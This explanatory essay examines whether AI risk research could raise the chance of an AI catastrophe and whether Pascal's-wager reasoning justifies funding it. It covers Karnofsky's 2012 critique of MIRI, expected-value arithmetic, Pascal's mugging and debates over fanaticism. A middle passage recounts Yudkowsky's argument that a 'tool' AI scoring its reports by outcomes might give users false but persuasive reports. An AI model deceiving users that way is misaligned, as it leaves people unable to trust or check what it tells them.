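# Can AI risk research make an AI catastrophe more likely, and does a Pascal's wager justify funding it anyway?

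## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI risk research is meant to lower the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. Foundations, governments and AI companies pay for it. Some critics suspect that some of this research makes a catastrophe more likely, for example by speeding up AI or by making the people who build it bolder. A common defence of the spending is that the stakes are so large that even a tiny chance of helping justifies the money, which is the reasoning of Pascal's wager. In 2012 a charity evaluator had to address both arguments in the same case.

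### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

Holden Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which assesses charities and recommends a few to donors. People kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Institute expected someone to eventually build a machine far more intelligent than any human, and it wanted a theory for making such a machine "Friendly", meaning that its goals would fit with what humans want. GiveWell (2010) had already published Karnofsky's opinion that AI carried enormous risks but that the Institute was not a strong choice for a donor.

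In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell still would not recommend the Institute. He thought that the Institute's arguments would raise the risk of an AI catastrophe if people accepted them. He denied that an "infinitesimal chance" that the Institute was right was a reason to donate. He also suspected that withholding money served the Institute's mission better than donating.

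Karnofsky's charge that the Institute was raising the risk rested mostly on a distinction between agents and tools. An agent works out which action would best achieve some goal and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but displays the result for a person to use or ignore. His example was Google Maps, which ranks the routes and leaves the driving to the user. He thought nearly all software worked this way or could easily be set up to, and that very powerful AI probably would too. With such a tool, people could look at its reasoning and test a proposed set of goals before any machine acted on them. He thought the Institute seemed to assume that powerful AI must be an agent and to be laying the groundwork for building one, so anyone it persuaded would be taking the more dangerous approach.

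That approach was dangerous because nobody could test it first. Karnofsky imagined that the Institute had built its agent and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its Friendliness. He still put the probability of a disastrous outcome above 90%. The proof might contain a mistake or establish the wrong property, as happens in cryptography even after decades of practice. The goals might match the programmers' intentions and still be catastrophic. Or the machine's model of the world might be wrong in a way that became apparent only after it had changed much of the world. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure, which rested on his belief that complex plans usually fail when people cannot try something, see how it goes and adjust.

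He held the lack of such feedback against the organisation as well. The Institute had set itself few measurable goals and had won few impressive endorsements, and its staff seemed to consider themselves unusually rational without the achievements to support this. Thieves had also stolen $118,803 from it in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080.

Karnofsky therefore advised donors to withhold money. Doing so would give a weak organisation a reason to improve, and donors could meanwhile put the money in a fund reserved for reducing risks of this kind until a better opportunity arose. He still thought the case for the Institute having some money was stronger than the case for its having as much as it did. He classed the argument from an infinitesimal chance as a form of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment about tiny probabilities and enormous payoffs, and pointed out that the Institute's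 own leading figures also rejected it.

In the post, Karnofsky also put the chance at over 90% that the contrast between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. So he thought the Institute's theory would most likely have no effect, but that if it did affect the risk of human extinction, it would increase that risk.

### The replies, and what changed by 2016

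After reading a draft, Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, told Karnofsky that the complaints were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong in ways that the Institute had never clearly explained in writing. He conceded less on the substance. He replied that building a Friendly agent is very hard, but that an unfriendly one is almost certain if nobody tries, so the difficulty is no argument against trying. He did not think that tools would solve the problem either, because agents are more powerful, and even if the first six teams are careful enough to build only tools, a seventh can still build an agent. He also denied that the Institute was asking anyone to bet on a tiny probability, since it believed that the probability of a large impact was not tiny.

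The argument that trying is better than not trying has a gap because it assumes that the attempt doesn't affect anything else, including how soon anyone builds such a machine and how many people set out to build one.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), the Institute's best-known researcher, argued that building a safe tool would take nearly the same insights, and so nearly the same team, as building a safe agent. To build a tool that follows the harmless-sounding instruction "Just show me the plan," somebody has to write a program that models the user and chooses what to display. If the program scores its reports by how well things turn out for the user, a false report that leads to a good result can score higher than a true one. Often the user could not check the report. For example, a machine might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no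 human could confirm that the protein would fold as predicted.

Yudkowsky also disputed that software would naturally develop as tools. Cars apply stability control without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, because waiting for a human would do more harm than the human's advice would do good. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and other well-known figures in AI had not seen tools as the obvious answer either, so the Institute was hardly negligent in not discussing them. These points are a good answer to the complaint that the Institute's work would be wasted if tools won, but they do less to show that laying the groundwork for agents was harmless. Developers have since built both tools and agents. A language model in a chat window answers questions and leaves the user to act, while the same model with access to a computer carries out long tasks by itself.

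Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) reported that he had gone from doubting the case for funding work on AI risk to advocating it. By then he was helping to run Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had grown out of GiveWell. In a longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he attributes most of the change to a mistaken inference about experts. In 2012 he had assumed that computer scientists ignored the Institute because they had strong counterarguments they did not bother to state, and his best guess was that these concerned tools and agents. After moving to San Francisco and meeting people who worked in machine learning, he found that their colleagues were mostly uninterested but had no concrete reasons. When Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014 with much the same message as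 the Institute's, he expected the field to ignore it or pan it. Instead it drew a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem. None of the researchers whose criticisms Karnofsky saw used his argument about tools. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise.

Karnofsky's two main reasons from 2012 also weakened. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, led him to think that an effective agent might be easier to build than an effective tool, and that either might be very hard to look inside. His reason about feedback weakened after he read about places such as Bell Labs and DARPA, the US defence research agency, that produced great value by making risky long-term bets with little competition or accountability. He still thought it unwise to back an idea merely because it seemed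 logical and had no obvious flaw. He also called his reasons for changing his mind "far from conclusive", and would not have blamed a reader for sticking with his earlier opinion.

These are reasons to take AI risk seriously and to tolerate speculative work on it, but they are much weaker evidence that MIRI's own work lowers the risk. The grants that followed reflect this difference. In 2016, after an extensive review of five of MIRI's best recent papers and results, Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 for MIRI despite "strong reservations" about its research. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), the technical advisers saw limited potential in MIRI's main agenda compared with other directions, and the consensus was that it would probably not be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy still recommended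 the grant, partly because MIRI had described the problem early and partly because its research might improve. In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support at $3.75 million over three years.

Karnofsky later went to work for the AI company Anthropic on its policy for handling the risks of its own systems, according to a biographical note by the podcast Clearer Thinking.

### The terms

MIRI's mathematics is an example of technical safety research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, or to detect when they do not. Another kind of AI risk research tests finished or half-finished models to learn whether they could, say, help an amateur make a weapon or deceive the people supervising them. Much of the work concerns strategy and policy, such as how companies and states compete, which laws would help, and what a government should do with a warning. Developers, meaning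 the companies or state projects that build the most capable systems, do some of each kind of research themselves.

An AI system's capabilities are the things it can do, as distinct from how safely it does them. Writing working software is a capability, whereas refusing to write a computer virus is a matter of safety. Refusing still takes some capability, because the system has to recognise the virus.

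An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. A disaster that killed a billion people would not count if civilisation recovered. In a 2014 conversation with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky about existential risk, Karnofsky said he preferred to think about the broader class of global catastrophic risks.

Funders often use expected value to compare uncertain outcomes. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. If a grant has one chance in ten of saving 1,000 lives and otherwise does nothing, its expected value is 0.1 × 1,000, or 100 lives. If it also has two chances in ten of backfiring and causing 1,000 deaths, and seven in ten of doing nothing, its expected value is 100 − 200, or −100 lives.

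The sign of the effect is whether the total is helpful or harmful. In AI risk research, the sign is good if a grant lowers the probability of catastrophe on balance and bad if it raises it. Larger stakes do not make a bad sign good. If a million lives depend on the grant instead of 1,000, with the same chances, the expected result is a loss of 100,000 lives.

All of this has to be measured against the counterfactual, what would have happened without the grant. When MIRI (2016) announced Open Philanthropy's $500,000 grant, it had also just received $300,000 from another donor, Blake Borgeson, and its plans to double the research team assumed that other supporters would keep giving. The grant's effect is therefore the difference between what MIRI did and what it would have done on the other money. The counterfactual also includes whatever Open Philanthropy would have funded instead. Karnofsky's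 2012 advice was a counterfactual argument too, since he was comparing a donation with a better-run Institute, or a better successor, a few years later.

### Useless, sometimes harmful, harmful on the whole

People who doubt the value of AI risk research may be making any of three claims, and they often slide from one to another.

The mildest criticism is that the research changes nothing and the money could have done good elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers came close to saying this about MIRI's agenda. An appeal to enormous stakes is meant to answer this criticism. If the research has any chance of helping and no chance of doing harm, a large enough possible benefit will outweigh the cost.

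A different claim is that some research backfires. One well-documented case would prove it, but a funder could still support plenty of research, since the sensible response is to identify and avoid the harmful projects. The appeal to high stakes loses its force here, because the same stakes multiply the harm. Karnofsky thought in 2012 that a donation to the Institute would probably do nothing, and that if it did have an effect, it would make extinction more likely. Someone who agreed with him could refuse to donate without any theory of tiny probabilities, because there was no expected gain for the stakes to multiply.

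A much more ambitious claim is that the field as a whole backfires, so that the world would be safer if nobody had done any of this work. A single project, good or bad, cannot settle this, because it depends on the total effect of everything the field has done, including unintended effects such as drawing talented people and money into AI. Karnofsky did not make this claim even at his most critical. He called reducing existential risk a promising cause and told donors to save up for it.

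A funder assessing a particular proposal starts by estimating how much the grant would change the probability of catastrophe and deciding how much weight such a small change deserves. The next step is to consider how the research could backfire. It could speed up AI development, make developers bolder or more competitive, create a false sense of security after small failures, or cause harm through its own tests and publications. The funder needs to add up the gains and losses before deciding whether to fund the work, change it or turn it down.

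## Stating the wager and estimating what a grant changes

Pascal's wager was originally an argument about belief in God. That argument and a later variant of it show which numbers a funder needs.

### Pascal's wager and the rival gods

Blaise Pascal, a French mathematician of the seventeenth century, thought that reason could not settle whether God exists. In the *Pensées*, notes that appeared after his death, he argued that people should bet on God anyway because it is the better bet. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* has two options and two possible states of the world:

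| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on God | Infinite happiness | Some finite result |
| Bet against God | Some finite result | Some finite result |

Let p be the probability that God exists. Betting on God has an infinite expected value, p × ∞ plus a finite amount, while betting against God has a finite one. This is true for any p above zero, whether one half or one in a billion. The pleasures a believer gives up don't change the result, because they are finite.

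The best-known objection is that the table leaves out the other gods. As Denis Diderot remarked in 1746, an imam could reason in just the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* gives a table for two rivals:

| | Yahweh exists | Allah exists |
|---|---|---|
| Worship Yahweh | Infinite reward | Infinite punishment |
| Worship Allah | Infinite punishment | Infinite reward |

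Each row now contains an infinite gain and an infinite loss. Infinity minus infinity has no definite value, so the calculation cannot favour either religion. The argument also doesn't show that people should believe in some god rather than none. Philosophers have imagined a "Professor's God" who rewards humble sceptics and punishes people who believe out of self-interest. George Schlesinger, who defended the wager, proposed choosing the most probable god when the expected values are all infinite. But that requires evidence about which gods are likely, and Pascal's argument was supposed to work without such evidence.

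For someone funding AI risk research, the equivalent of a rival god is the possibility that the research causes the catastrophe.

### The same bet with a finite prize

No research grant offers an infinite reward, so the closer comparison is Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky (2007) introduced in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is an exponent tower of about 7.6 trillion threes. The stranger's number, 3^^^^3, is far larger still, but it is finite.

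Yudkowsky was worried about a standard way of assigning probabilities, in which a hypothesis becomes less probable as its shortest description gets longer. A very short description can specify an enormous number, so the lives at stake can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. A machine that multiplied the two would pay the stranger. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, but that he had no satisfactory solution.

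In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to persuade Pascal to hand over his wallet. The mugger promises to bring back ten times its contents, and Pascal thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that he will. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal replies that he is much less likely to deliver such a large payment. So the mugger claims to have magic powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a million billion). The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would break even. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, an expected gain of 100 days for the loss of one, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

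The size of the probability matters when the prize is finite, whereas Pascal could ignore it in the original wager, which offered an infinite prize. At a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, he should refuse any offer below 10 quadrillion days. The probability can also fall as the promise grows, so his reply to the second offer was a good one. The mugger wins by getting Pascal to state a probability before hearing the prize. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue with a Pascal who at first refuses to state one that early.

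Rival possibilities also cancel less easily when the rewards are finite. Infinite rewards are all the same size, so one can easily claim that those of competing gods cancel out. Yudkowsky pointed out that huge finite rewards cancel only if their probabilities match exactly, and that otherwise even the smallest difference in probability determines which choice is better.

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) builds a Pascal's mugging out of existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret group is preparing a plague that will wipe out humanity, and that the brewery that makes the local ale also develops vaccines but is £2 short on its electricity bill. The descendant gives the plague one chance in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, for a combined probability of one in a quadrillion. Since 10 quadrillion people might live on Earth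 if humanity survives, buying the stranger a pint saves an expected ten lives. When the descendant objects that anyone could invent an equally wild story for the opposite choice, the stranger answers that the two stories need not be equally probable.

Hiller and Hasan defend a version of Pascal's protest. They think he can discount a tiny chance of a great reward when the opposite choice might bring many similar, unmentioned rewards. Their argument is a reasonable answer to a stranger in an alley, because Pascal has no more reason to expect a miracle from paying the stranger than from walking away. It would also answer a request for a research grant, but only if the evidence that the research would help were no better than the evidence that it would do harm.

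### The wager as an argument for funding research

As an argument for a grant, the wager has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An existential catastrophe caused by AI would cost an enormous number of lives, N.
2. The grant would lower the probability of that catastrophe by some amount, d.
3. A funder should choose the option with the highest expected value, and the expected value of the grant is d × N lives.
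4. N is so large that d × N is more than the same money would save elsewhere, even if d is tiny.
5. The funder should therefore make the grant.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) argued along these lines about existential risk in general, writing that on many theories of value even relatively small reductions in the risk have enormous expected value. He put the loss from an existential catastrophe above 10 quadrillion lives, even without counting space settlement or digital minds. Lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, would then save at least 100 million expected lives. Thorstad quotes Bostrom's figures in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series arguing that such estimates are inflated.

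The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill compare such work with ordinary charity. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) argues that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. They use distributing malaria nets as a rough upper limit on what money can achieve in the near term. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, if humanity has even a 0.1% chance of lasting another billion years, with ten billion lives in each century, the expected number of future lives is 100 trillion. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24 once space settlement or digital minds are allowed for.

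An earlier draft, quoted in the critical essay *Against longtermism*, supposes that $1 billion of well-targeted grants would lower the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001%, and that smaller sums would have a proportionate effect. A $10,000 donation would then lower the probability by one in ten billion. With one quadrillion future lives, a figure the draft also uses, that would save 100,000 lives in expectation. The same donation would save about three lives if spent on malaria nets, which the draft prices at $3,500 per life saved. The comparison is only as reliable as the 0.001% figure, which is an assumption.

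If N is finite, the chance that a grant helps has to be above a threshold. People sometimes shorten the wager to the claim that any chance is enough, which would be true if N were infinite. At $3,500 a life, $1 million spent on malaria nets saves about 286 people. If N is the 8 billion people now alive, a $1 million research grant saves more people in expectation only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about one in 28 million. If N is 10 quadrillion, the threshold is about one in 35 trillion.

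N may be smaller than the large estimates suggest, because preventing one catastrophe does not prevent the next. When Balfour's Pascal says he is 99% sure that something else will wipe out humanity, the value of the pint falls from ten expected lives to a tenth of one. A post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre makes the same point with a model in which r is the risk in each century and v is the value of one century. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth fv/r. If r is 20%, even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than five centuries. So people who think the danger is high and will stay high have less reason to call the stakes astronomical. An advocate can reply that the danger will fall sharply once people know how to build advanced AI safely, but would have to defend that claim separately.

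Many people who work on AI risk reject the comparison with Pascal, as Muehlhauser did when he answered Karnofsky in 2012. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry on *Pascal's mugging*, people wrongly apply the label to high-stakes cases regardless of their probability. Yudkowsky has said he regrets inventing the term. He thinks if one project has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, funders should be able to find another with a better chance. He also points out that each extra dollar adds very little to the probability of success in any large effort that either succeeds or fails. He considers this Pascalian only if the effort as a whole is almost certain to fail.

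### The chance that the grant makes the difference

Another objection to the label is that AI safety cannot be a Pascal's mugging because the probability of catastrophe is high. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows why this fails. In the post's example, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for a passer-by's wallet. The passer-by thinks there is one chance in a "bajillion" that the stranger can do it. The stranger replies that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people, and that this cannot be a Pascal's mugging because the chance of hell is 50%.

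He is right about the 50%, but it is no reason to give him the wallet. The passer-by needs to know how much the chance of hell would change if he paid, and the answer is hardly at all. For a grant, the same quantity is

d = (probability of catastrophe without the grant) − (probability of catastrophe with it).

If the risk is 50% and the grant cannot affect it, d is zero. If the grant would cut the risk from 2% to 1.9%, d is one in 1,000, which would make the grant extraordinarily good. A high risk leaves more room for improvement, but it can also mean the problem is too hard for the grant to make much difference.

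When Thornley's post also appeared on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that people who mention the high risk are usually discussing what a government or society should do. Thornley accepted that a government facing a high risk could probably reduce it, but he thought the same assumption about one person was too doubtful to leave unstated. A foundation is somewhere between the two, because it can support a group of researchers but cannot pass a law. Another commenter argued that a tiny chance of making a difference is no reason to refuse if many such contributions add up to a large reduction in risk. That is a good argument if other people do contribute and their work does not merely duplicate what the grant would fund.

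Thornley thinks that an individual's chance of averting a catastrophe is high enough to act on. He argues that the outcome is still open and that almost anyone is within about four introductions of a president or the head of an AI company. This shows that influence is possible, but it is little evidence of how strong that influence would be or whether it would reduce the risk.

Others defend acting on such a small chance by comparing it with ordinary activities. In an election with N voters, one voter's probability of deciding the result is roughly between 1/N and 10/N, depending on how close the election is. With ten million voters, that is between one in ten million and one in a million, yet few people would call voting a case of Pascal's mugging. A scientist who joins the search for a malaria cure also has a small chance of making it arrive sooner.

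One defender of AI risk research estimated a single researcher's chance of making the difference, at a time when the whole field was equivalent to about 25 people. He assumed a 10% chance that somebody would build a superintelligence within 100 years, and a 30% chance that more and earlier work could solve the safety problem. He also assumed that a team of five people working for their whole careers would supply 1% of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points. The team's chance of making the difference is then 0.1 × 0.003, or 0.03%, and each member's share is 0.006%, about one in 17,000. That is far better than a voter's chance of making the difference in an election. But five people would add much less to today's larger field, and he accepted that others might find his numbers far too optimistic.

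Some critics say the real chance is much smaller, and others say nobody has grounds for stating one. The second criticism is harder to answer. The voter's probability comes from a model that anyone can check against past elections. Cancer researchers see new treatments reduce deaths, so they have some idea how often research like theirs succeeds. Nobody has a list of AI catastrophes that research prevented, and each number in the estimate of one in 17,000 could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

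In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, suggests asking a mugger who claims to be an alien for evidence, because money given to a con artist is not available if a real alien turns up. He then discusses people who claim that AI will inevitably bring about armageddon. A funder can likewise ask for evidence before funding a research proposal, since money spent on a weak one is not available for a better one. A lack of evidence leaves the funder with a wide range of possible values for d rather than showing that d is zero. Whether to act on the average of that range is a separate question about small probabilities.

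### What a million dollars might buy

Suppose, for illustration, that the whole field spends $10 billion and thereby removes one percentage point of existential risk from AI, and that a $1 million grant reduces the risk by the field's average amount per dollar. The grant is one ten-thousandth of the total, so it removes one ten-thousandth of a percentage point of risk, or one in a million. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the grant saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at a cost of $125 each.

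The table changes one input at a time by a factor of ten, first in the grant's favour and then against it.

| Input | Value in the example | Changed to | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the field's work | $10 billion | $1 billion, or $100 billion | $12.50, or $1,250 |
| Risk that this work removes | 1 percentage point | 10 points, or 0.1 point | $12.50, or $1,250 |
| Lives at stake | 8 billion | 80 billion, or 800 million | $12.50, or $1,250 |
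| Effect per dollar, compared with the average | Equal | 10 times, or one-tenth | $12.50, or $1,250 |
| Size of the grant | $1 million | $10 million, or $100,000 | $125 in both cases |

Malaria nets cost about $3,500 per life saved, 28 times as much as the $125 per expected life for the grant in the example. The grant still costs less than nets if any one input is ten times worse than assumed, but not if two are, which raises its cost to $12,500. If the first four inputs are all ten times worse, each expected life costs $1.25 million, and if they are all ten times better, it costs about a cent. Since nobody knows any of these inputs to within a factor of ten, the $125 estimate is weak evidence in favour of a particular grant.

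In their draft, Greaves and MacAskill suppose that $1 billion removes 0.001% of risk, which is 100 times less favourable than the assumption in this example. At that rate, saving one person now alive costs $12,500, and malaria nets are the better buy. Their case for funding AI research then depends on counting future lives, which bring the cost down to ten cents per life if there are a quadrillion of them. If the research is more effective, the lives of people now alive are enough to justify funding it. According to a passage in the discussion of *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, reducing existential risk saves lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities if each percentage point costs less than $234 billion, whatever value a funder gives to future generations.

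The assumption about average returns could be wrong in either direction. Early funders may already have paid for the most useful work, and according to the same discussion, a further percentage point might cost over $100 billion. But in a young field, the most useful idea may be one nobody has tried. The grant's effect is also below average if another funder would have paid for the work anyway. If that is 90% likely, and the other funder would have nothing else useful to fund, d falls to a tenth of its value.

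For a particular proposal, a funder can estimate d from the steps between the grant and its effect instead of from a field-wide average. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the research succeeds, a 10% chance that developers then adopt the result, and a 10% chance that nobody else would have produced it in time. Suppose also that the result, once in use, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives one in a million again. These numbers are as invented as those in the first calculation, but they are easier to debate because an expert can judge whether the method is likely to work and a developer can say whether it would use the result.

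Both calculations assume that the grant either helps or does nothing. Likewise, the stranger in Thornley's story either makes the coin land heads or leaves it alone; he cannot make tails more likely. But research can make a catastrophe more likely. A commenter in the same discussion of existential risk and future people thought it unclear whether past efforts, apart from recruiting and training people for the field, had done more good than harm. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe is worth 8,000 expected lives only if the grant has no chance of causing one.

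## Deciding how much a very small probability should count

A funder may estimate that a grant has only a minute chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. Suppose the chance is one in a trillion for a $1 million grant, and 10 quadrillion future lives depend on the outcome. The grant would save 10,000 lives in expectation, compared with 286 if the same money bought malaria nets, but the grant would almost certainly achieve nothing. Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough gain is better than a certain modest gain. Few people like this view, but it is surprisingly hard to reject.

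### From a sure good to a near-hopeless gamble

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. The dying person accepts, and the devil then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth accepting. The person dies that night after 50,000 swaps, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

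Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, uses lives saved instead of years and sets out the two premises. The first is transitivity, which means that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The second, which he calls Minimal Trade-Offs, is that for some fraction r slightly below 1, a large enough increase in the prize always makes up for cutting its probability from p to r × p. Starting from a certainty, n of these trades reduce the probability to r^n, which falls below any positive number if n is large enough. If r is 0.999999, about 21 million trades bring it below one in a billion. Each gamble is better than the one before, so by transitivity the last is better than the sure good at the start. The argument does not depend on the rule that people should maximise expected value.

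The fraction r has to be the same in every trade. Someone who would give up 0.1% of the probability in the first trade, 0.01% in the second, 0.001% in the third and so on could trade forever and still have a better than 99.8% chance of the prize.

To stop the chain, a person must deny transitivity or refuse a trade. Someone who denies transitivity may prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, and so be willing to pay a little for each swap and end up with A again. Refusing a trade means that at some point no prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower probability, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Wilkinson admits that some people will think timidity a minor drawback if it avoids fanaticism, so he adds an argument about ancient Egypt.

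### Ancient Egypt and the value of everything else

Suppose that, under some theory, a sure gain v is at least as good as a probability ε of any prize V. If the theory ranks whole worlds, it must also count everything else of value, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt or is going in distant galaxies. The choice doesn't affect this other value, but nobody knows how much of it there is. Let B be that unknown amount, and let u be any total value for the world. The sure gain raises the total from below u to at least u only if B is below u by v or less. The gamble does so with probability ε whenever B is below u, provided that V is large enough.

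If B is uncertain enough, a near miss is always less likely than ε times the chance of any miss. The gamble then has a better chance of reaching any given total, and it is very hard to deny that such an option is better. So someone who would reject the gamble on its own must accept it because they don't know enough about Egypt. Wilkinson adds that this person may know they would go back to rejecting the gamble if they learned the truth about the past, whatever it was.

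The uncertainty doesn't have to be very large for the argument to apply to a typical grant. Wilkinson's examples use a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails, and the argument works if the curve's width (its scale parameter) is at least v/ε. For a choice between saving 286 lives for sure and a one-in-a-million chance, that is 286 million lives, which is much less than anyone's uncertainty about how many lives the universe contains. Wilkinson cites Christian Tarsney's argument that reasonable uncertainty about inhabited planets is enough for many gambles with probabilities of one in a billion, and probably for much smaller ones. Someone can resist this argument if they doubt that the tails are so thick or that distant planets should matter to a grant.

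Philosophers still dispute the argument. Russell (2021) examines it in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, together with a similar one by Beckstead and Thomas. Wilkinson defends its premises against objections from Russell and Goodsell in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Tarsney (2023) reaches a related conclusion with a different argument in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. He argues that completely rejecting fanaticism conflicts with three plausible principles, including that any outcome could be better or worse than it is.

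Fanaticism has its own paradoxes. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, so its expected value is infinite. That makes it better than any payout it can produce, and anyone who had played it would want to swap the winnings for a new ticket. Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatical theory must either accept gambles like this or give up an even more basic principle. Fanatics would also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good, as in Pascal's original wager. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are nearly sure that infinite value is impossible but still spend almost everything they have looking for it instead of building a utopia.

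Many people find fanaticism absurd. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about low probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as likely to convict when a fingerprint match had a 1 in 100 chance of being false as when the chance was 1 in a million. These results give less reason to trust the intuition against fanaticism, but they aren't evidence for fanaticism.

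### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero, an idea the philosopher Bradley Monton has revived. According to Wilkinson, Monton argues that maximising expected value works well over a very long series of bets, but that people live only once and don't make enough bets for their luck to average out. Wilkinson replies that each person's moral decisions are part of a series made by countless people, so the rare wins do eventually happen.

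That reply works less well for AI risk than for most charity, because the grants all aim to prevent the same event. If 10,000 funders each lower the probability of a catastrophe by one in a million, together they lower it by one percentage point, and there is still a 99% chance that all their money makes no difference.

A threshold rule would also ignore every outcome if a funder described the outcomes in enough detail, because each would then have a tiny probability. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a version that ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at both ends, except to break ties. Pruss (2022) also proposes trimming the extremes.

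Trimming would hardly affect most AI grants. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10% and a grant would lower it to 9.9999%. At that level of risk, neither catastrophe nor survival is improbable, so the rule counts both, and the grant keeps nearly all its expected value. According to *Summary tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen holds that discounting small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugging without undermining the case for prioritizing the far future.

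To exclude the grant, the threshold must apply to the probability that the grant makes the difference. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post, does something similar by also discounting small changes in probability, to stop the devil's trades. But *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* points out that rules which ignore improbable states of the world can produce circular preferences or violate the principle that an option is better if it turns out at least as well in every state and better in some.

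Another difficulty is that grants that each fall below the threshold can cross it together. A foundation that ignores any chance below one in 100,000 of making the difference must reject eleven grants with a one-in-a-million chance each if they arrive one at a time. If they arrive as a single programme, their combined chance is about 11 in a million and the foundation can approve them. Applicants could therefore get around the rule by applying together. Pruss thinks this kind of accumulation is the biggest objection to ignoring small probabilities, since a person who receives the same offer repeatedly through an eternal future will almost surely lose by always declining. He thinks trimming can answer the objection. *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* describes a similar mismatch, in which discounting for each individual gives a different result from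 discounting for the population.

The foundation could apply the threshold to the whole field instead, but the field's chance of making a difference may be as high as 1%, so the rule would exclude very little. The rule also gives odd results near any threshold. Under it, a chance just below the threshold of creating 10^80 good lives is no better than a chance just above the threshold of creating one.

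The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that we may ignore tiny probabilities because nobody can calculate with unlimited precision. Wilkinson objects that the same tolerance for imprecision should apply to the threshold below which we ignore them. Someone who may ignore probabilities below a threshold ε may then also ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all of them.

### Putting a ceiling on value

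A funder can instead count every probability, however small, and limit how much any outcome can be worth. In decision theory, utility is the number a person assigns to an outcome before multiplying by its probability. If utility can't exceed some ceiling C, a gamble with probability p is never worth more than p × C, and a sure good worth v is better whenever p is below v/C. For example, a funder might count the first lives at nearly full value and additional lives at less and less, with a ceiling equal to 100 billion lives at the starting rate. A $1 million grant would then have to lower the probability of catastrophe by at least one in 350 million to do better than nets, even if the future could contain 10 quadrillion people.

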